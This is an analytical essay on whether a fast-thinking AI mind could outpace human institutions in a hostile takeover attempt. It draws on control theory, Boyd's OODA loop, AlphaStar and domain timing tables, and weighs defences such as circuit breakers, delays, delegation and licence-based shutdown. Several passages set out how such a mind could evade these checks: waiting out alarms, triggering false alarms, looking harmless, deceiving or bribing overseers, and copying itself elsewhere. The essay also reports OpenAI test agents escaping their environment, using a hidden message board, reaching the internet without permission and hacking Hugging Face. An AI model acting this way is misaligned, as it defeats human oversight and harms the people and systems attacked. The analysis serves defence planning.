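Karl Åström and Björn Wittenmark's textbook *Computer-Controlled Systems* recommends, as a rule of thumb, that a controller take roughly 4 to 10 measurements in the time the system takes to respond to a change. For a greenhouse that takes an hour to warm up, the controller would measure every 6 to 15 minutes.

Measuring much more often than this achieves little. If the temperature can drop at any moment, the controller detects the drop after half the measuring interval on average, and the greenhouse then needs an hour to recover. With hourly measurements, the average total is 90 minutes. Measuring ten times as often, every 6 minutes, reduces it to 63 minutes, but another tenfold increase, to every 36 seconds, only reduces it to 60.3.

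Some institutions already make decisions about as often as the rule recommends. Economists often estimate that a change in interest rates takes one to two years to have its full effect on prices. If it takes 18 months, the rule calls for a decision every two to five months, and the US Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year. A mind in charge of interest rates would gain little by reconsidering them every hour, although it could prepare for each decision more thoroughly. In a banking panic, when depositors can withdraw their money within hours, a faster response could determine the outcome.

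### When ten times faster matters

The same reasoning applies to a plan whose error grows faster the longer it goes uncorrected. Suppose the error doubles every hour, each correction reduces it to 1 unit, and the plan fails if the error reaches 100 units. By the formula for the prediction horizon, the mind has 6.6 hours after each correction to make the next one.

| Time between corrections | Largest error | Result |
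|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1,024 (if the plan could continue) | Fails |
| 1 hour | 2 | Works |
| 6 minutes | 1.07 | Works |
| 36 seconds | 1.01 | Works |

Going from ten hours to one keeps the plan from failing. The next tenfold increase in speed nearly halves the largest error, and the one after that reduces it by only 6%.

Thinking faster shortens only the time spent thinking in each decision cycle. If a ten-hour cycle contains nine and a half hours of thinking, a mind that thinks ten times faster completes it in 1.45 hours, and the plan works. If the cycle contains one hour of thinking and nine hours of waiting for news, it still takes 9.1 hours, and the plan fails.

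A further tenfold speedup in thinking changes almost nothing if the mind already corrects its course several times before the system can respond, or if it spends most of each cycle waiting. It also does little for a forecast limited by measurement error. The speedup can decide the outcome when thinking takes up most of the cycle and the cycle is slightly too long to keep errors under control. The longest cycle that keeps errors under control can change during a contest, because an opponent's reactions may make the situation change faster.

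## Contests between a fast mind and human institutions

People who notice a hostile plan will try to stop it. A fast mind would have to finish each move before they responded, or change the situation so often that their responses no longer fit it. Its chances depend on how long its decision cycle is compared with theirs, and on which steps take up the time in each.

### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and influential military theorist, divided the decision cycle, which military writers call the OODA loop, into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means making sense of what has been observed, using experience and existing beliefs. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd advised operating at a faster tempo than an adversary or, better still, getting inside the adversary's loop. The adversary would then be unable to form an accurate picture of events and would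 become confused and disordered.

A mind's speed makes an institution's response obsolete only if the response relies on details that the mind can change before the institution acts. Suppose a ministry takes a month to find a suspicious bank account, agree on what to do and freeze it. If the mind moves its money every day, the ministry will freeze an account that has been empty for weeks. A freeze on all transfers would still work, because it doesn't depend on where the money is.

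Waiting also limits how many moves the mind can make in that month. If each move takes a person ten days of thought and one day of waiting for news and results, the person makes about three moves while the ministry makes one. A mind at s = 10 makes 15, and a mind at s = 1,000 makes almost 30, which is the limit at any speed.

Boyd's examples show that there are ways to shorten a cycle other than thinking faster, such as having better information. In the Korean War, American F-86 fighters fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. *Non-Book Review*, an online essay about Boyd's briefing on conflict, explains that F-86 pilots made good decisions faster because they could see their enemies better and keep track of the fight, even if the MiG could outmaneuver them in theory. A typical estimate is that they shot down two MiGs for every F-86 lost, but the ratio was only slightly better than one to one against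 more experienced MiG pilots.

Boyd also wrote that the Mongols, though outnumbered, operated inside their enemies' decision loops, which suggests that a single fast mind might do the same against billions of people. But he credited the Mongols with superior leadership, military intelligence, communications and mobility, and a mind whose only advantage was thinking speed would start with none of these.

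### When judgment or information sets the pace

A 2010 profile of Boyd from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, calls "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an oversimplification of his work. *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on his ideas, describes an imaginary contest in which one side has the faster loop but the other can tell what its opponent is thinking. The slower side can take the initiative because it decides where and how the contest happens.

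Jim Storr, a British officer, doubted that armies work in a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A division apparently needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, so one loop should take at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr concluded that armies observe, orient and act continuously and decide only occasionally. If he is right, a fast mind can't rely on a gap between one human move and the next, because people may act while they are still working out what to do.

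Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, defends Boyd against the charge that he cared too much about speed. Johnson says Boyd considered orientation the most important step in the loop because it shapes what people notice as well as what they decide. Johnson argues that AI can speed up narrow tasks with clear rules but doesn't understand the political and cultural setting of a war. Trying to go faster can also weaken human judgment, since people under time pressure are more likely to defer to a machine.

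Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion through economics. AI makes prediction cheaper, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, and both are often scarce in war. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), matches Boyd's four steps to data, prediction, judgment (deciding how much each possible outcome is worth) and action. They expect machines to do well in logistics, where data are plentiful and goals are clear, and people to keep their advantage in strategy and command. They also expect a clever adversary to respond to good predictions by changing the problem, so wars fought with AI may drag on.

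These criticisms concern machines that lack human judgment. A mind with ordinary human abilities would have that judgment and could use it s times as fast. The difficulty of judgment might even give it an advantage, because it could decide what it wanted without persuading a cabinet, a parliament and several allies. Speed would help less with the shortage of data. If the mind can learn of a government's decision only from the public announcement, it has to wait for the announcement.

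### AlphaStar's limits

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II, is a useful test because DeepMind restricted how fast it could act. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, and they build bases and command armies in real time, so stopping to think puts them at a disadvantage.

In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professional players, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with Komincz's 390, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. By these measures it was no faster than a professional, but in some battles it briefly exceeded 1,500 actions per minute, with a precision that people can't match. It could also watch every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera.

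Komincz then won a live game against a version of AlphaStar that had to use the camera. He kept flying a small force into its base, and each time AlphaStar brought its army back to defend. It reacted promptly but didn't recognize the pattern, which in Boyd's terms is poor orientation. One game is weak evidence, but it shows how a slower player can exploit a faster one's reactions.

DeepMind tightened the limits for the version of AlphaStar it described in *Nature* in October 2019. It used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, though a single action could include both selecting a unit and giving it an order. It still ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the game's official ladder, so it didn't need superhuman reflexes to outplay nearly all of them.

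AlphaStar benefited from extensive practice. Each program in the January version gained up to 200 years of playing experience in two weeks by playing many games in parallel. A fast mind could similarly use its speed to prepare before a contest instead of reacting faster during it. AlphaStar's results can't show how much thinking ten times faster would help an average player. Testing that would require players of equal skill with different speed limits.

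### Clocks in six domains

In StarCraft, both players' units obey orders at once. Outside games, the time each side needs depends heavily on the domain. The comparison below gives one typical step by an attacker and one human response in each of six domains.

| Domain | Attacker's step | Human response | Steps per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Make a trade: under 10 milliseconds | React to a signal: 250 milliseconds | 25 or more |
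| Persuasion | Send a 294-word message: under 1 second | Write an expert's reply: 95 seconds | 95 or more |
| Computer networks | Take one action in a break-in: 10 to 20 seconds | Disclose the break-in: 5 days after it began | 22,000 to 43,000 |
| Law | Register a company: 1 day | File a defence to a lawsuit: 28 days | 28 |
| Military movement | Carry out a division's operation: 24 hours | Plan one in reply: 12 hours | 0.5 |
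| Industry | Turn spent nuclear fuel into weapon parts: 1 to 3 months | Detect that fuel is missing: 3 months | 1 to 3 |

The trading time comes from Sandberg, and the persuasion times come from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The network times come from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The legal times are for England. The government there registers most companies within a day of an online application, and a defendant who acknowledges a claim normally has 28 days to answer it. The military times come from Storr. The industrial times are the International Atomic Energy Agency's estimate of how long the work would take and its target for detecting a theft.

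The last column shows where speed could put people at a severe disadvantage, but a high number there doesn't mean the attacker wins, because these steps differ greatly in importance. A fast mind can shorten its own steps in markets, messages and networks, where human responses are already slow by comparison. It can do little about the time a division needs to move or a chemical plant needs to process fuel. The inspectors' target works because it depends on the chemistry, so it would stay the same even if the thief thought a million times faster.

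Distance can also affect how long humans have to respond. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough time for leaders to telephone each other, but only five between Islamabad and Delhi. A mind at s = 1,000 would have three and a half subjective days to think during those five minutes, though it couldn't make the missile arrive any sooner.

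People can respond outside the domain where an attack happens. They can answer a break-in by unplugging a computer, or a flood of messages by arresting the person who paid for them. A plan that needs several domains can also go only as fast as the slowest one it can't avoid. A mind that starts with a household's savings may take longer to gain machines and helpers than to do everything else in the plan.

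### From attack to attribution

The Hugging Face attack gives exact dates for a contest in a fast domain. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents when some of them escaped from the test environment. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report, give this order of events:

- **About 9 July:** first attempt to leave the test environment
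- **11 to 13 July:** break-in at Hugging Face
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible
- **About 20 July:** OpenAI and Hugging Face first discuss it
- **21 July:** OpenAI says publicly that its agents did it

OpenAI told Reuters that its report contained several inaccuracies but didn't say what they were. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* reports that OpenAI employees found the evidence in their own logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The attack had ended five days earlier.

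Most of the delay came from not recognizing what was happening. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. But more than a month later, the leaders who dealt with a related incident on 5 July still didn't know that the board existed. Quicker reactions from those leaders would have made little difference, which supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that speed is often not the main limit.

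The attack is also evidence about the effect of using many agents. METR found that about 700 agents took part, and Fortune (2026) reports 17,600 actions in total, most of which failed. That averages about 25 actions per agent, or roughly one every two hours during the break-in. A human hacker could match that pace, but 700 human hackers would be much harder to find and organize. Hugging Face described three effects of such agents, only one of which is directly about speed. They let an attacker replace failed routes faster, try more routes, and leave defenders with more evidence to interpret.

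### Decisions made in advance

People who can't think fast enough during a crisis can do some of the thinking beforehand. Bostrom considers this possibility in *Superintelligence* when he distinguishes between fast, medium and slow takeoffs, a takeoff being the rise of AI from about human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a medium one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

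Sandberg explains the difference between slow, medium and fast takeoffs by what people have time to do. In a slow takeoff, society can respond with carefully considered decisions. In a medium one, there may not be time for that, but people can still use "cached" actions, which are planned in advance and quick to start. In a fast one, events move too quickly for human decisions to matter, though decisions built into machines beforehand might still matter if the machines can detect the danger. The same event can be fast for a parliament but slow for a security team on duty all night.

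Some air-defence systems already predict where an incoming missile will be and fire at it automatically, under conditions that a person sets before the attack begins, according to White (2026), deputy director of a strategy centre at the US Army War College. White recommends requiring near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accepting less in defensive fighting where survival depends on speed. He wants systems to default to restraint when there is uncertainty.

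A hidden opponent could exploit such rules by feeding the system false signals, which White warns could trick it into a predictable response that helps the attacker. Sandberg gives an accidental example from 2013, when the Israeli military posted a message recalling the Yom Kippur war of 40 years earlier. Oil prices jumped because traders who stopped to check it would have acted too late. Rules set in advance are least effective against an opponent that looks harmless, since it never meets the conditions for a response. An opponent that can wait may also outlast the rules, as people forget why they exist or make exceptions.

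### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically stops an activity when some measurement crosses a limit. During the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cut the value of US shares by about a trillion dollars within minutes. A circuit breaker then paused trading in one important futures market for five seconds, which helped end the fall. A person can barely read a headline in that time, but a program that takes 10 milliseconds per trade could make 500 trades.

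A breaker's usefulness depends on the measurement that triggers it. Sandberg warns that breakers stop the events their designers described but may let others through, which can create a false sense of security. A trigger that is too sensitive causes frequent false alarms. Suppose a real attack happens on one day in 1,000, and a breaker detects 99% of attacks but also stops work on 1% of ordinary days. In 1,000 days it will trip about 11 times, and only one of those will be a real attack. The staff may soon start to ignore it or raise the limit. An opponent could wait for that to happen, or speed it up by causing more false alarms.

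A limit can still be useful when the opponent knows what it is. If a bank blocks withdrawals above £10,000 a day, a thief who takes £9,000 a day to avoid attention needs 112 days to steal £1 million, however fast the thief thinks. Delays work similarly. Sandberg notes that governments can impose speed limits, such as delays on stock markets. If a data centre held every outgoing message for an hour, a mind at s = 1,000 would wait six subjective weeks for each one to leave, and people would have an hour to read it.

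### Local governors

Empires faced a similar problem when news travelled at the speed of a horse. Sandberg argues that an empire can't hold a province if rebels have time to fortify their positions or raise an army before the capital's troops arrive. Suppose news takes 20 days to reach the capital, which needs 10 more to assemble an army and 30 to march it to the province. If the rebels need only 40 days to prepare, the army arrives 20 days too late. A local governor with troops five days away could stop them without waiting for orders.

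Modern armies call this mission command. Senior officers set the aim, and junior ones decide how to achieve it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the idea to the Prussian military reforms of the 19th century. Boyd thought lower-level units should work at a faster rhythm within the slower rhythm of the levels above, so that the whole force stayed coordinated. A hospital could likewise let its night staff disconnect the building from the internet without calling the director first.

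Delegation works well against an obvious local attack but less well against one that looks harmless in each place. If a mind orders one ingredient of a poison from each of ten suppliers, every local manager sees an ordinary sale. Someone at the organization's slower, higher levels has to compare the orders. The OpenAI team that noticed odd behaviour in May had a similar difficulty, because its observation was most useful to people looking at other parts of the problem. Local units may also act on a false alarm, and a hidden opponent could set one against another.

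### Fast defenders and power switches

Defenders could use fast machines of their own. An attacker running at s = 1,000 would have no speed advantage over a defensive program that ran equally fast. The program would also have information about its own network and could use years of records that the attacker has never seen. But the defender has to protect every entrance to that network, and a single mistake may be enough to let the attacker in.

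Fast tools are most useful for tasks that people have defined clearly, such as blocking known malicious programs. A person may still have to decide whether an unusual order is fraudulent, which brings back the human delay. An attacker could create such cases to fill up the reviewers' queue. It could also wait until the defenders relied completely on their program, then look for a flaw in it. Tools from several makers would be less likely to share a flaw.

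People can stop even the fastest mind by turning off its computers, but only if they suspect it and know which computers to turn off. An organization may also take weeks to decide to press a switch that a guard could press in half a second. OpenAI ran the computers that its agents were using in July, but didn't find out about the break-in until it was over.

A better arrangement might make continued operation depend on permission. If a computer switched itself off every week unless two people renewed its licence, the mind couldn't win by waiting for them to lose interest. It would have to look harmless every week, or deceive or bribe the people responsible. It could also try to copy itself somewhere else. But very fast thinking probably needs powerful chips and a lot of electricity, so a mind that escaped to ordinary computers might lose much of its speed.

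Waiting is risky for the mind too, because people may replace the software it planned to attack or build other minds that are just as fast. If its main advantage is speed, a long wait could eliminate it.

### Two days and two years

Two imaginary plans show how much the outcome depends on waiting. Each would take a person 100 days of thought. The first is a computer break-in with 1.9 days of unavoidable waiting. The second involves building factories and requires 729.9 days of waiting, or about two years. In both cases, human institutions need 30 days to respond after they notice something is wrong.

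| Speedup factor (s) | Break-in | Factories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.9 days | 829.9 days |
| 10 | 11.9 days | 739.9 days |
| 1,000 | 2.0 days | 730.0 days |
| Unlimited | 1.9 days | 729.9 days |

If the mind worked at human speed, an institution that noticed the break-in plan on the first day could respond with 72 days to spare. At s = 10, the institution would respond 18 days too late. The mind would need only s = 3.6 to finish before the institution's 30-day response, so a thousandfold speedup is far more than it needs. But a prepared response that took one hour could stop the break-in at any value of s, as long as the institution noticed the attack early enough.

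Speed hardly affects the factory plan. Even an infinitely fast mind would save only 100 days out of more than two years, and institutions that noticed the plan at the start could respond 24 times before it was finished. The mind's success would depend much more on staying hidden. Suppose monthly inspections each have an independent 5% chance of discovering the plan. To stop it, institutions would have to discover it in one of the first 23 inspections, because after that a response would come too late. The chance that they do is 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%. It falls to 21% if each inspection has a 1% chance of discovering the plan, and rises to 99% if each has a 20% chance.

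These figures are too optimistic if the inspections aren't independent. A disguise that fools an inspector in January will probably fool the same inspector in February. The mind might also run the factories as an honest business for the first 728 days. The institutions would then have only two days to catch a plan that took two years to prepare. Limiting what any factory owner can do could work better than waiting for evidence of bad intentions.

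Finishing first may not end the contest either. The institutions' first response to the break-in arrives 28 days after the mind has succeeded, and more can follow every month. A court may freeze whatever stolen money remains, and the owners of a network the mind has taken over may disconnect it and restore their files from backups. To keep what it has won, the mind would have to destroy the institutions' ability to respond or defeat each response for years.
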